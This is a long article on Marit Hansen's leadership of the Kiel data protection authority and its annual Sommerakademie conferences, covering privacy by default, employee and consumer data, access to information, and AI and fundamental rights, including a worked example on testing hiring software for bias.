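# Marit Hansen and the ULD Sommerakademie conferences on digitalization and AI

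## The Kiel data protection authority, its head and its annual conference

The Sommerakademie ("summer academy") is a one-day conference on data protection held in Kiel, the capital of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, on a Monday in late summer. The state's data protection authority, the Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz (Independent State Centre for Data Protection, ULD), organises it. Marit Hansen, a computer scientist, became head of the ULD and host of the conference in 2015. Since then, conference topics have included default settings, automated profiling, artificial intelligence (AI), data sharing and the design of computer systems.

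### What the authority does

In Germany, a federal commissioner supervises data protection at federal bodies and in a few industries, such as telecommunications, and each state has its own authority. The ULD supervises public and private bodies in Schleswig-Holstein, from town halls and the police to companies, medical practices and sports clubs.

Most of the ULD's work begins with a complaint. According to its activity report for 2020, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2021* (2021), the office received 1,497 written complaints in 2020 and passed 278 to other authorities. Of the 1,219 it dealt with itself, 812 concerned companies and other private bodies and 407 public ones. It gave advice in 808 cases. It opened only eight inspections in the public sector and five in the private sector without a prior complaint.

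The ULD can warn an organisation that is about to break the rules, reprimand one that has broken them, and order it to change or restrict what it does with people's data. In 2020 it issued 42 warnings, 50 reprimands and 13 such orders. It can also impose fines, but imposed none in 2019 or 2020. The ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026*, which covers 2025, reports fines. One case concerns the analysis of customer data for advertising, and another concerns a doctor who published patient data when answering an online review.

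The ULD received 2,276 complaints in 2025, almost 40 percent more than the year before, and organisations reported 775 data breaches, up 29 percent. The ULD attributes the rise in complaints to greater public awareness and perhaps also to AI, since some complainants apparently take advice from the AI systems built into search engines, and language models can write the complaint for them.

The office also advises on state policy, and in 2020 the government or parliament consulted it on 25 new pieces of legislation. In June of that year Hansen joined an advisory board of eleven experts, convened by the state chancellery, on changes to the law and ethical guidelines for the use of AI. The board was supposed to produce results quickly, but the ULD reported that the pandemic prevented many of its meetings. It did hold a public session in Kiel that September.

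The ULD is responsible for access to information as well as data protection. Under Schleswig-Holstein's access to information act, anyone may ask a public body for information it holds, without showing a particular interest in it. People who get no answer, or a refusal they think is wrong, can turn to the ULD. Hansen therefore had two titles, commissioner for data protection and commissioner for access to information.

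The ULD is responsible both for keeping personal data confidential and for getting official files released. It is practical for one office to do both because the two questions often arise over the same file, and judging a refusal based on privacy requires knowledge of both laws. In 2020, public bodies that turned down requests cited personal data especially often. Several of them did not weigh privacy against the public interest in disclosure, ask the people concerned for consent, or check whether they could release the rest of the file until the ULD intervened.

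The ULD's handling of individual requests for documents suggests that it does not favour secrecy, even though it is a data protection authority. One public body called a request abusive because the applicant had quoted from the document she was asking for and so, it reasoned, must already have it. The ULD saw no sign of abuse, because it can be worth knowing whether an authority holds a document. In such disputes the ULD mainly mediates and, if that fails, objects formally.

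### Hansen's path to the office

Hansen holds a German *Diplom* in computer science and has worked for the Schleswig-Holstein commissioner since 1995. She built up the ULD's unit for projects on technical data protection, where staff work with researchers on systems that respect fundamental rights. She then served as deputy commissioner for about seven years. Karlstad University in Sweden awarded her an honorary doctorate in April 2020, and later programmes list her as "Dr. h. c."

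The conference's own papers give different years for when Marit Hansen became commissioner. The ULD's *Gastgeberin der Sommerakademie 2016* (2016), a one-page note on the host, dates her election to 2016, while its *Gastgeberin der Sommerakademie 2017* (2017) has her in office since 2015. The 2016 date is plainly a slip. State premier Torsten Albig spoke at the handover on 3 September 2015, and the title page of his *Rede von Ministerpräsident Torsten Albig zur Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo Weichert* (2015) records both the farewell to her predecessor, Thilo Weichert, and her own arrival.

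Her second term is better documented. The Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Wahl der Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz* (2020) is a joint nomination by government and opposition parties: the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens, Free Democrats and the SSW, the party of the Danish and Frisian minorities. Parliament re-elected Hansen on 18 June 2020, and her six-year term began on 28 September.

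That term ran out in late September 2026. On 30 September, ntv's *Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden* (2026) reported that a candidate named Ambrock is to become state data protection commissioner and that the change of office is close. The broadcaster ran it in its joint regional news for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein. The headline does not name the state, but the timing suggests Schleswig-Holstein.

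### A conference day in Kiel

The format has changed little in ten years. According to the ULD's programme, *Datenschutz neu denken!* (2016), Hansen opened that year's conference at nine. Six speakers followed with twenty minutes each, among them a judge, a law professor, the head of the national consumer federation and a researcher on privacy engineering. Hansen then chaired a panel with all six. After lunch the audience split up for the Infobörsen ("information exchanges"), parallel workshops usually with one expert and a moderator from the ULD. The ten workshops that year ran in two rounds and included practical topics such as email encryption and the inspection of smart televisions.

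The day closed with a second panel, on state, national and European data protection policy. The panelists were the head of the state chancellery, the state's chief information officer, a newspaper editor and Weichert, the former commissioner. In this closing panel, people from the state government have to answer in front of specialists, and the ULD has kept the format. The September 2026 programme, in the ULD's *Sommerakademie 2026* (2026), ends with a panel on whether the state's digital policy needs to change, could go further or is just right.

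By 2026 the morning programme was fuller, with seven talks of ten or fifteen minutes and two panels. The number of workshops had grown to twelve, each lasting an hour. Two dealt directly with AI. One covered how the memories that AI systems keep can influence people, and the other AI and the legal duty of data protection by design.

The full conference fee, including lunch, was €70 in 2016 and €92 in 2026, and public authorities paid about half. Private individuals from Schleswig-Holstein also got the reduced rate in 2016, but in 2026 only authorities did. According to the ULD, in the years before the pandemic each conference drew just under 500 people from all over Germany and abroad.

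Offener Kanal Kiel, the local public-access broadcaster, records the talks and panels in the main hall and broadcasts or publishes them. The organisers also relay the event to a separate room where nobody films, for participants who would rather stay off camera.

The recordings are the best evidence of what a speaker argued, but they cover only the main hall. What people said in the workshops, including the two on AI, is mostly lost unless a speaker left slides. The ULD keeps slides from past years on its website. These give a speaker's points in order, but usually without the reasoning between them, and a bullet point may be a thesis, a question or somebody else's view that the speaker went on to reject. Programmes are weaker evidence still, because they show only whom the ULD invited and on what subject. A speaker's notes can be just as uninformative. The outline of the talk in Hansen's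 *Mit Datenschutz zu Informationsfreiheit by Design* (2022) is four lines long, and the last line is a question about how to do "by design" with data protection.

Hansen did not give a talk every year. The 2016 and 2026 programmes list her only as welcoming the audience, chairing a panel and drawing the conclusions at the end, and in 2026 also as a member of the first panel. For such years, the choice of theme and speakers gives some indication of her priorities but little of her arguments. The main subjects since she took over are listed below.

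| Edition | Subject |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2016 | Rethinking data protection: tools for better data protection |
| 18 September 2017 | "Informational non-determination" and privacy by default |
| 2020 | Cancelled because of the pandemic |
| 12 September 2022 | Hansen's talk: "With data protection to freedom of information by design" |
| 2023 | Artificial intelligence and fundamental rights |
| 2024 | Data sharing |
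| 2025 | "In alarm mode: security and data protection?" |
| 14 September 2026 | Data protection by design and by default |

In the years before the pandemic, the Sommerakademie also covered consumer data protection and employee data. In 2020, the ULD cancelled the conference for the first time since the authority was founded. Hygiene rules would have allowed only a few participants, and the ULD believed the event depended on people meeting in person. It prepared for 2021 instead.

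### Two legal ideas behind the programme

The older of the two is informational self-determination. In 1983 West Germany planned a census with a long questionnaire and intended to let authorities use some of the answers to correct their local registers of residents. Many citizens objected, and some challenged the census law before the Federal Constitutional Court. On 15 December 1983 the court upheld most of the questionnaire but struck down the rules on sharing the data. In its ruling, it recognised that each person has a right, not named in the constitution, to decide in principle how others disclose and use their personal data.

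The court derived this right from human dignity and the free development of personality. It reasoned that because computers can store data without limit and combine them at will, a harmless detail may become revealing when linked to others, so no item of personal data is trivial in itself. People who cannot tell what others know about them will also begin to watch their own behaviour. Someone who expects the authorities to register attendance at a demonstration may stay at home, which the court saw as a loss for democracy as well as for the individual.

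The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, provided that a clear law sets out the purpose and the restriction goes no further than necessary. Offices like the ULD owe part of their standing to the judges' view that independent data protection commissioners are important for making the right effective, because citizens can hardly see for themselves what happens inside a computer system.

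All this assumes that people make decisions about their data. The theme of the 2017 conference was "informational non-determination", in which people do not decide because they feel overloaded or helpless, want to avoid the effort, or have given up. If that is common, a right to decide does little good unless somebody has set up the system sensibly beforehand.

The second idea is a duty to do that. Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, applies to the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. Its first paragraph, on design, requires the controller to take technical and organisational measures that put data protection principles into effect, such as collecting no more data than necessary. The controller must do this both when choosing the means of processing and during the processing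 itself. How much it must do depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the risk to people.

Under the second paragraph, the controller may by default process only the data that each specific purpose requires. This applies to the amount of data, the extent of their use, how long they are stored and who has access. A social network, for instance, may not make a new profile public until its owner chooses to.

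Under the first paragraph of Article 25, a clinic that wants patients to book appointments online has to consider encryption, access rights and deletion before it picks the software, and maintain these safeguards afterwards. Under the second, the clinic may not require patients to give their employer or hobbies if it does not need that information to make the appointment. Clinics rarely write their own software, but Article 25 does not bind manufacturers. The GDPR only encourages them, in a recital, to build suitable products. The ULD can therefore order the clinic to change its processing, but has no comparable power under the GDPR over the company that sold it the system. The ULD calls this the regulation's "manufacturer gap".

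The idea that technology itself should protect people is older than the GDPR. In Kiel it goes back at least to the 1996 Sommerakademie, whose title translates as "Data protection through technology: technology in the service of fundamental rights". In its invitation for 2026, the ULD traced a recurring theme of its conferences back to that edition. The link fit the anniversaries, thirty years since the 1996 conference and ten since the GDPR entered into force, and it also fit the 2026 theme. The invitation begins with a GDPR recital according to which data processing should serve mankind. The English version has "designed to serve mankind", while the German has no word for design. The ULD based its theme on this difference, emphasizing that how people design the processing determines what risks it carries for others.

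In the same text, the ULD distinguished the GDPR's duty of data protection by design from the 1996 slogan "data protection through technology". The duty is broader because it also covers organisational measures, such as who in the clinic may open which file and who checks that old records have been deleted.

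## The editions of 2017 to 2022 on self-determination, default settings and automated profiling

The 2017 conference on "informational non-determination" took place on 18 September, eight months before the GDPR began to apply. In the programme, the ULD (2017) proposed "privacy by default" as a solution for people who do not decide about their data, because it would protect them without any effort. The ULD also conceded that the idea sounds good in theory but is hard to implement.

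Hansen's keynote lasted a quarter of an hour. Its written record, Hansen (2017), *Herausforderung „Informationelle Nichtbestimmung“*, consists of 22 slides with keywords and pictures. Hansen (2017), *Funktioniert Datenschutz im Unsichtbaren?*, contains some of the reasoning missing from the slides. It is a prose summary of a talk she gave in 2016 at the conference of FIfF, an association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility.

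### Four reasons for not deciding

Hansen began with the 1983 right to informational self-determination and contrasted it with *Fremdbestimmung*, in which others decide for a person. She then discussed the person who makes no decision, a case that neither term covers.

She gave four possible reasons. Some people feel overloaded or find it convenient to leave things alone. Some find too much to configure in the settings. Others try, cannot get it to work and feel helpless. Some have resigned themselves because they believe they have no choice.

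A good default setting helps some of these people more than others. It spares the busy and the helpless a task they would not have managed. It does little for the resigned if they are right and the service turns away anyone who keeps the protective setting. But whenever users leave the settings alone, the provider's choice takes effect, so not deciding usually ends in *Fremdbestimmung* (determination by others).

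### Products with identifiability built in

According to Hansen, products in 2017 hardly ever had data protection built in, and many instead had features that made it easy to identify people and link their data. Her main example was the tiny yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to every page. The dots are almost invisible, but anyone who knows the code can read the printer's serial number and the time of printing from them. Hansen called this data retention in colour printing. The example was topical because in June 2017 US authorities had arrested Reality Winner, a contractor suspected of leaking a National Security Agency document, and a security blog had found such dots on the copy a news site published online.

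Her other example was photographs. Phones and digital cameras store extra information in the image file, often including the coordinates where the picture was taken, and this information can remain in the file when the owner shares it.

The printer does not fit Hansen's four reasons very well. Its owner does not know there is anything to decide about the dots, which is different from being too busy to decide or being resigned to them.

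App users do at least see a permission request, but Hansen complained that they could only accept or refuse it. They had hardly any options and often had to give an app access to their address book, location or microphone. In the 2016 talk she quoted WhatsApp's terms of use, under which users regularly supplied the phone numbers in their address book and confirmed that they were authorised to do so. Few users can have asked all their contacts, so one person's agreement covers the data of many others who never saw the request.

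Anyone who tried to hand over less data ended up in what Hansen called an undefined situation. A typical cookie notice warned that some functions might not work properly if the visitor refused. It did not say which ones, so the visitor could not weigh the loss against the gain.

Under these conditions, she argued, companies changed their products only after an incident. She mentioned the visibility of profiles in social networks, the coordinates in shared photos and "Facebook parties", where crowds of strangers turned up because the host had accidentally made the invitation public. Demand for better settings came from waves of outrage. People only become outraged if they notice an incident and connect it with its cause, so outrage is least likely to correct the harms that are hardest to see. A host will notice several hundred strangers in the garden, but someone who gets a worse offer because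 of a profile will probably never find out.

### Which apps belong on a protective phone?

Hansen proposed relying on Article 25 GDPR, which requires protective default settings, instead of waiting for incidents. But she warned that the best default is not always obvious, asking, for example, which apps come preinstalled on a "data protection by default" smartphone.

In the answers she had collected, some people wanted no apps at all, while others wanted only the phone app, or the phone app and an app store. Others wanted all the manufacturer's apps, or a selection of tools that users can protect themselves with. Some instead said that users must be able to remove every app, that unused apps must not transmit data, or that the phone should always ask the user.

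In a footnote, Hansen called this a trap question, because it contains no "specific purpose". The slide has no further explanation, but the default under Article 25 depends on what each purpose requires, which nobody can determine without knowing the purpose.

An elderly man who wants to make calls and get help if he falls needs a phone that can use his contacts, which can stay on the device, and his location when he presses the emergency button. A journalist who meets confidential sources would want an encrypted messenger and no location function. A phone with no apps would collect the least data, but it would suit neither of them. Nobody has yet fixed a purpose for a general-purpose phone on a shop shelf, so no list of apps can be correct for it.

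Counting apps is also misleading, because a single app can send off the whole address book while another transmits nothing and may do no harm. The answer about unused apps comes closer to Article 25 than any list, because it concerns what happens to the data.

Tying the default to a purpose has a weakness, since the organisation that processes the data usually also chooses the purpose. A weather app that shows the forecast for Kiel needs only the name of the city. If the provider defines the purpose as showing the forecast wherever the user is, the app needs the user's location all day. The GDPR requires purposes to be specific and legitimate, which should exclude vague ones such as "improving our service", but providers still have considerable freedom in defining them.

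### Why asking the user fails

Hansen held that always asking the user does not work once sensors are everywhere, although it seems the approach most faithful to self-determination. She also held that switching sensors off without knowing the consequences is risky.

The 2016 talk explains the first point. Visiting one web page can set off hundreds of further connections in the background. Even users who know about them can hardly intervene in each one, and detailed queries take more time and skill than one can reasonably expect of most people. The processing is even harder to see in internet-connected homes, cars and watches.

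Another problem is whom to ask. The person who installed a smart home system may know what it records, but a tenant, employee or visitor may not. Hansen wanted the operator to warn these people, and pointed to an older telephone rule. Anyone who wanted an itemised bill for a household line had to confirm that everyone who used the line knew about the bill.

The slides contain no example of the second point, but a sensor that detects whether somebody is in a room could serve as one. The sensor may also control the heating or an alarm, so a person who turns it off for privacy may lose that function without realising it.

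Hansen concluded in 2016 that deciding case by case is practically impossible with hidden technology, and that informational self-determination had always been more a goal than a reality. She suggested a model closer to organ donation or a living will, in which people state their wishes once and others act on them later. She listed technical means, including rules that stay attached to the data and assistants that act for the user. She added that attached rules can have side effects and that people would have to be able to trust the assistants.

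### Protection as the starting point

The keynote ended with a demand for data protection as the starting point, combined with openness about risks. People could then move knowingly from low risk to high risk. Hansen expected this to reduce risks, but added "side effects?"

Of her examples, the photographs support the demand best. If a service removes the coordinates by default, people who want to show where they were can add them again, but if it leaves them in, nobody can recall them once the picture is in circulation. Too much protection is therefore easier to correct than too little, which is a strong argument for protective defaults.

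Protective defaults are less effective with apps. Hansen had pointed out in 2016 that a default is often only a starting point, which people can change afterwards. A provider that wants the address book can ask every time the app opens, or refuse to provide the service until the user agrees. The default then only delays the transfer until the user taps to accept. For the default to be effective, the law would also have to limit what providers may demand in return for a service.

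The printer dots show another limit, since users have no setting to change. Only the manufacturer could remove the dots, so they fall into the GDPR's "manufacturer gap". Turning a sensor off is not always safe, so Hansen's question about side effects matters. She had already said in 2016 that one solution for all situations was unrealistic in many areas.

Protective default settings make sense mainly where a product works without the extra data and people can add that data later. Elsewhere, these defaults need other rules to support them.

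### What the other speakers said

Peter Schaar, a former federal data protection commissioner, spoke directly after Hansen. The full text of his speech is available as the ULD's *Informationelle Selbstbestimmung im 21. Jahrhundert* (2017). He agreed that technology must complement the law, but he put more faith in the individual's decision. He said data protection officials should inform people and secure their freedom of choice, not act like know-alls who protect people from themselves.

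Schaar did not think current consent forms achieved this. He thought sweeping declarations of consent had the opposite effect, and he criticised platforms that demand personal data in return for supposedly free services. He wanted encryption, systems that leave decisions to the individual, and tools that help people state and enforce their preferences. These tools resemble the assistants in Hansen's 2016 talk. The disagreement is about how much people can still decide when they face too many decisions.

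Schaar argued that people subject to automated profiling have hardly any chance of learning what conclusions companies draw about them, even though the consequences can be serious. He proposed a legal duty to disclose the algorithms used, so that discrimination could be detected. He also doubted that removing or replacing names would still protect people enough, given the amount of data and better methods of analysis. Default settings do not solve that problem, because a profile can contain conclusions that the person never entered.

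Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, presented the companies' perspective. In her summary, *Informationelle Nichtbestimmung aus Sicht der Wirtschaft* (Dehmel, 2017), she asked how a company can usefully inform people who do not want to know, and whether not deciding can count as consent in certain cases. The summary does not include answers to these questions.

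The GDPR has a clear answer to the second question. Consent requires an unambiguous act, and a recital excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. The European Court of Justice confirmed this for pre-ticked boxes in October 2019. But companies may also process data without consent for a legitimate interest, if the person's interests do not outweigh it. People who disagree then have to object, so not deciding in effect allows the processing.

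In 2018, before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply, many organisations sent emails asking for consent. The editors at the civil liberties group Humanistische Union wrote in their introduction to Hansen and Polenz's consumer guide, *Die EU-Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*, that most of these emails were probably worthless because they did not meet the requirements for valid consent.

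Lorena Jaume-Palasí co-founded AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines automated decisions and their effects on society. The sheet for her talk, Jaume-Palasí (2017), *Technikneutrale Ethik*, gives her biography and a title to the effect that data protection falls short, but no argument. Given her work on discrimination and public goods, she may have objected that data protection focuses on individuals and their data and misses effects on groups. If so, Hansen could have answered that data protection is about people and not data. In 2016 Hansen had wanted designers to examine a system's effects on society as well as on individuals. But better default settings alone would not meet the objection, because a system can disadvantage a whole group even when every member has fully protective settings.

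### 2018: data about employees

Employers' power over employees is more obvious than an app provider's power over users. In its invitation to the September 2018 conference, the ULD (2018) described software that analyses applicants' voices to pick out suitable candidates, and bonuses for employees who use fitness and sleep trackers to prove that they live healthily. The GDPR lets member states make their own rules for employment. Germany's were "rather meagre", according to the ULD, so labour courts had to settle the limits of surveillance case by case. The ULD asked whether, after decades of discussion, an employee data protection law was due.

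The programme gives only the title of Hansen's talk, "Why we need an update". Her position is clearer from a short talk she gave in Berlin nine months later, Hansen (2019), *Beschäftigtendatenschutz*. She argued that employees usually cannot consent freely, and that employers should not rely on consent in such cases. An applicant who refuses a voice analysis, for example, risks not getting the job, so a signed consent form is weak evidence of free consent. She also listed fair application procedures and a ban on invasive methods among the possible tools.

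The fitness bonus is a harder case. In a workshop at the 2018 conference, Polenz (2018), a ULD expert, explained section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act, under which employees can in principle consent to the processing of their data. Anyone judging whether that consent was free must consider the employees' dependence on their employer, but a legal or economic advantage to them can indicate that it was. A bonus is such an advantage, but it also puts pressure on employees who would rather not wear a tracker. Hansen, who warned in Berlin of growing pressure to be measured, therefore had reason to distrust a bonus that the law can treat as a sign of free consent.

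Hansen accepted some monitoring of internet use at work and proposed four stages for it. The employer begins with totals that identify nobody, talks to staff if it suspects misuse, then introduces a plan for suitable logging or blocking, and only as a last step records what an identifiable person does. Employees should know the stages beforehand, and the staff council and data protection officer should take part.

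Peter Wedde, a professor of labour law, made the most definite demand in *Beschäftigtendatenschutz der Zukunft* (2018), calling for a law with clear duties and prohibitions and effective sanctions. He also wanted works councils to have a real right of co-determination on data protection, so that individual employees would not have to confront the employer alone.

The demand has so far produced a draft but no law. The federal ministries of labour and the interior circulated the draft in October 2024, but it went no further after the governing coalition broke up the following month. The current reform concerns supervision. Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* that the federal cabinet adopted key points on 2 December 2026 for revising the Federal Data Protection Act in 2027. The federal commissioner would take over supervision of most businesses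 from the states. Employees of a company in Kiel would then no longer complain to the ULD, but the plan does not settle what their employer may do with their data, which still depends mainly on section 26, the GDPR and the courts.

The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' data rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study that Turki (2026) reported on in *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein*. Germany's governing parties want to go further, and agreed in July 2026 to press the EU to exempt small and medium-sized companies from the GDPR altogether. Dachwitz (2026), in *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen*, noted that these made up 99.3 percent of German companies in 2023. The December key points do not include this exemption.

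### 2019: consumer profiles and individual prices

The following year's conference dealt with consumers. *Verbraucher im Fokus* (2019), the ULD's invitation, described how companies track people online and combine the results into detailed profiles. Companies use these profiles for advertising and to sort people into categories, and can also use them to change prices for individuals or groups or to set contract terms. The harm from individual pricing rarely causes outrage, because customers normally see only their own price. The right to ask a company for one's data could help, but the ULD observed that companies often answered incompletely or not at all.

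Hansen titled her talk "Consumers in focus, consumers at the centre", a play on words. Companies have long had consumers in focus as targets, and the ULD wanted them to treat people fairly instead. In her slides for a talk in Stuttgart that April, Hansen (2019), *Verbraucherinformatik*, she wrote that the technology for this was hardly new, since privacy by design and privacy-enhancing tools went back to about 1995.

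Christian Thorun, a consumer policy researcher, compared data protection with organic food. He cited a survey in which 92 percent of respondents considered protecting their personal data important (Thorun 2019, *Datenschutz*). This suggests that people who leave their settings alone are not simply indifferent, although saying yes in a survey takes little effort. Thorun also asked how far companies should go beyond their legal duties, which matters more if consumers cannot see how companies treat them.

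### 2022: access to information by design

At a workshop in 2019, Benjamin Walczak of the ULD introduced the idea of applying "by design" to the ULD's other task, access to official information (Walczak 2019, *Informationsfreiheit by Design*). The conference returned to the subject in September 2022, when Hansen, speaking as commissioner for access to information, argued that openness gives citizens more control over the authorities and strengthens trust in democracy.

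Hansen proposed preparing for disclosure when designing an authority's systems. Staff would separate information they can release from information they cannot, assess the risk and consider whether to anonymise the data. They would also use common standards and check afterwards whether equal requests received equal answers and whether anyone could link the published data to a person. She summed this up as "Fair Data Sharing by Design" instead of learning from disasters.

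Arne Semsrott of FragDenStaat, a platform through which people send requests to authorities, wanted to go further. In *Informationsfreiheit by Design* (Semsrott, 2022), he asked that authorities check data protection when they create a document, so that they could publish it later without further checks. Hansen insisted that general preparation cannot replace examining individual cases.

Semsrott's proposal would save a lot of work and remove a common reason for delay, but a check made at the beginning can go out of date. A report on a workplace accident may name nobody, but a newspaper article published a year later may contain enough detail to identify the injured person. For documents without references to individuals, such as a road-building plan, an early check should usually be enough. Hansen's advice to use different designs for different situations allows for that distinction.

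The conference of Germany's information commissioners, the IFK, also took up the idea and set up a working group led by Schleswig-Holstein, with Baden-Württemberg, Bremen, Hesse and Thuringia. The group's first results, the IFK's *Prinzipien der Informationsfreiheit mit Fokus auf „Informationsfreiheit by Design“*, followed in November 2022. They were intended as a basis for requirements for electronic filing systems, among other things.

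The federal reform package of July 2026, by contrast, includes plans that Dachwitz describes as the de facto abolition of access to information held by the federal government. Schleswig-Holstein has its own law, so those plans would not apply to requests to its authorities.

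## The 2023 edition on artificial intelligence and fundamental rights

The conference on 11 September 2023 addressed whether data protection is fit for AI, less than ten months after ChatGPT became public. The ULD's programme, *Vom Volkszählungsurteil zur DSGVO* (2023), lists three anniversaries: forty years since the census ruling, fifteen since the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems, and five since the GDPR began to apply. The ULD asked whether these milestones still fit a world in which anyone can use AI and the EU wants organisations to pass on more data. It also asked how to avoid unwanted effects of data protection tools that are good in themselves.

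In its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2024), the ULD concluded that the GDPR works, because it both allows organisations to process data and protects fundamental rights. Hansen's keynote dealt with issues that data protection cannot settle alone.

### Rights as tectonic plates

In *Die Plattentektonik der Grundrechte für die digitale Gesellschaft* (Hansen, 2023), a set of 19 slides, Hansen compared fundamental rights to continental plates that collide and lock together. On Earth, this produces mountains, rifts, volcanoes, earthquakes and tsunamis. She added that the comparison holds only up to a point. One difference is that legislators and engineers can change the systems in which rights collide, whereas nobody can steer a continental plate. Hansen herself ended by calling for design with foresight.

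Hansen listed the problems of AI as keywords with question marks: explainability, complexity, whether people can tell a machine from a human, false information, "hallucination" (a model's invented statements) and bias. She had been more specific about invented statements a month earlier in her Oslo talk, *AI and Data Protection* (Hansen, 2023). There she said that a language model is not a knowledge base and called it "unreliable by design" for many of the uses under discussion.

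In a second list, Hansen asked how fast automated decisions happen, whether anyone can understand, audit and stop them, and what happens to the rights of the people affected. In Oslo she contrasted immediate effects with remedies that come too late. For example, if a computer stops a welfare payment on 1 January, a successful objection in March comes too late to cover January's rent.

One of her Oslo examples was SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from several authorities to flag possible benefit fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. Hansen asked who should be able to inspect such a risk model.

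She also mentioned a case then pending at the European Court of Justice about Schufa, Germany's largest credit agency. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, but a bank could argue that its staff decide and the agency only supplies a score. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it.

### Four theses from the ULD's own staff

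In *KI lernt Datenschutz* that afternoon, ULD employees Martin and Walczak (2023) put forward four theses that turn many of these keywords into questions an office could ask before buying a system.

| Thesis | Questions behind it |
|---|---|
| "AI is a data jungle" | Who sees what users type in? Does the provider train on it? Can others extract it with clever commands? |
| "AI talks nonsense" (in Low German, "KI schnackt dumm Tüch") | How likely are errors? Does the system give sources? Does it discriminate? |
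| "AI is like a sausage factory" | What went into the training data, and with whose permission? Who runs the system, and with what interests? |
| "AI needs supervisors" | Who is responsible? How can people get their data corrected or deleted? How secure is the system? |

The question about sources has become easier to answer since 2023, because many chatbots now search the web and link to the pages they use. Deletion is still hard, because a model has no separate row for each person that an office could delete, as it could in a database. Training spreads information across a very large number of numerical values. In Oslo, Hansen went through possible remedies, from opt-out signals on websites to "machine unlearning", and noted that the effects of removal requests were unclear and that unlearning was still being researched. A filter can keep a name out of the answers, but the information may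 remain in the model.

Martin and Walczak considered a data protection impact assessment generally necessary for AI systems. In their closing slides, they noted that some of the legal questions were new and that the supervisory authorities were still working on their positions.

### Where data protection collides with other aims

The main part of the keynote was about conflicts between data protection and other rights and interests. The conflict with IT security concerned "zero trust", an approach that treats no user or device as trusted and checks every access. The check can take into account the time, the place, the state of the device and whether the person is behaving as usual. Recognizing usual behavior requires a record of people's habits, which for employees means when and how they work.

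Hansen considered zero trust a good starting point in principle and thought its techniques need not be invasive. But she rejected checks that intrude too far on employees, and warned that pure distrust damages how an organisation deals with mistakes. This can also weaken security, because an employee who has clicked on a fraudulent link should report it within minutes but may keep quiet if they expect to be treated as a suspect.

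Hansen asked what competition authorities would think if app stores required developers to provide data protection by design and by default. The French competition authority gave an answer in March 2025, when it fined Apple €150 million over the consent prompt that Apple requires before apps track users. It found that Apple had abused its power by implementing the prompt in a way that burdened other companies, though it did not object to the aim of protecting users.

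The consumer protection example was about gatekeepers, companies that control access to a market or its data. Hansen drew on an article calling for the common good instead of a data monopoly. Spreading the data over several organisations weakens the gatekeeper, but she noted that it also makes the system more complex and responsibilities harder to sort out. For example, a customer who wants their data deleted may have to find out which company holds it.

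Collecting less data helps protect the climate by saving storage and electricity, but the spare systems that keep a service running after a failure use more. Hansen also listed the location of data centres and the use of AI to detect attacks, but did not say how she would weigh them.

### Checking for discrimination: a hypothetical example

The conflict between data protection and protection from discrimination is the hardest to resolve through design. Hansen pointed out that anyone who wants to find bias in a system usually has to process additional, often sensitive data. Article 9 GDPR prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion and several other subjects unless an exception applies.

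In an invented example, a company uses AI to sort 1,000 job applications, 800 from members of the ethnic majority and 200 from members of a minority. The system rejects 35 percent of the majority applicants and 60 percent of the minority applicants, 400 in total. If the company does not know who belongs to which group, it sees only the overall rejection rate of 40 percent, which would be the same if the system rejected 40 percent of each group.

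Even the two separate rates do not explain the difference. Suppose the system looks at whether applicants hold a German vocational certificate:

| Group | With certificate: rejected | Without certificate: rejected | All: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 160 of 640 (25%) | 120 of 160 (75%) | 280 of 800 (35%) |
| Minority | 15 of 60 (25%) | 105 of 140 (75%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

Among people with the same qualification, the system rejects both groups equally often. The gap arises because fewer minority applicants have the certificate. Under German equal treatment law, even a neutral criterion can discriminate if it disadvantages a group without good reason, so whether the gap is unlawful depends largely on whether the job requires the certificate. To find the cause, the company had to link ethnicity and qualifications for every applicant. Deleting the ethnicity column would have hidden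 the problem without changing the rejections.

Hansen also mentioned purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may not simply reuse data for another purpose. Here the rule would have to keep recruiters away from the ethnicity data. In Oslo, she had used a real case of bias, a "gender penalty" in welfare fraud detection software, and asked who defines fairness if a system is to be fair by design. That question matters because the system in the table is fair by one measure and unfair by another.

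The original AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, was not enough. Providers also had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to organisations that build or use any AI system or model. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities responded by recommending that such processing still be allowed only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported.

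The resulting amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, a summary by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy, it gives providers and users of AI a broader legal basis for processing data when this is strictly necessary. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the AI Act still generally leaves the GDPR unaffected but makes an exception for the new Article 4a.

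The company in the example would therefore have a better chance of running its check lawfully, but it would still have to get the data. German employers seldom ask about ethnicity, applicants do not have to answer, and guessing from surnames produces errors. The company could instead submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name. This would show whether the system reacts to names without using anyone's sensitive data, but it would miss the effect of the certificate.

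### From data protection to fundamental rights impact assessments

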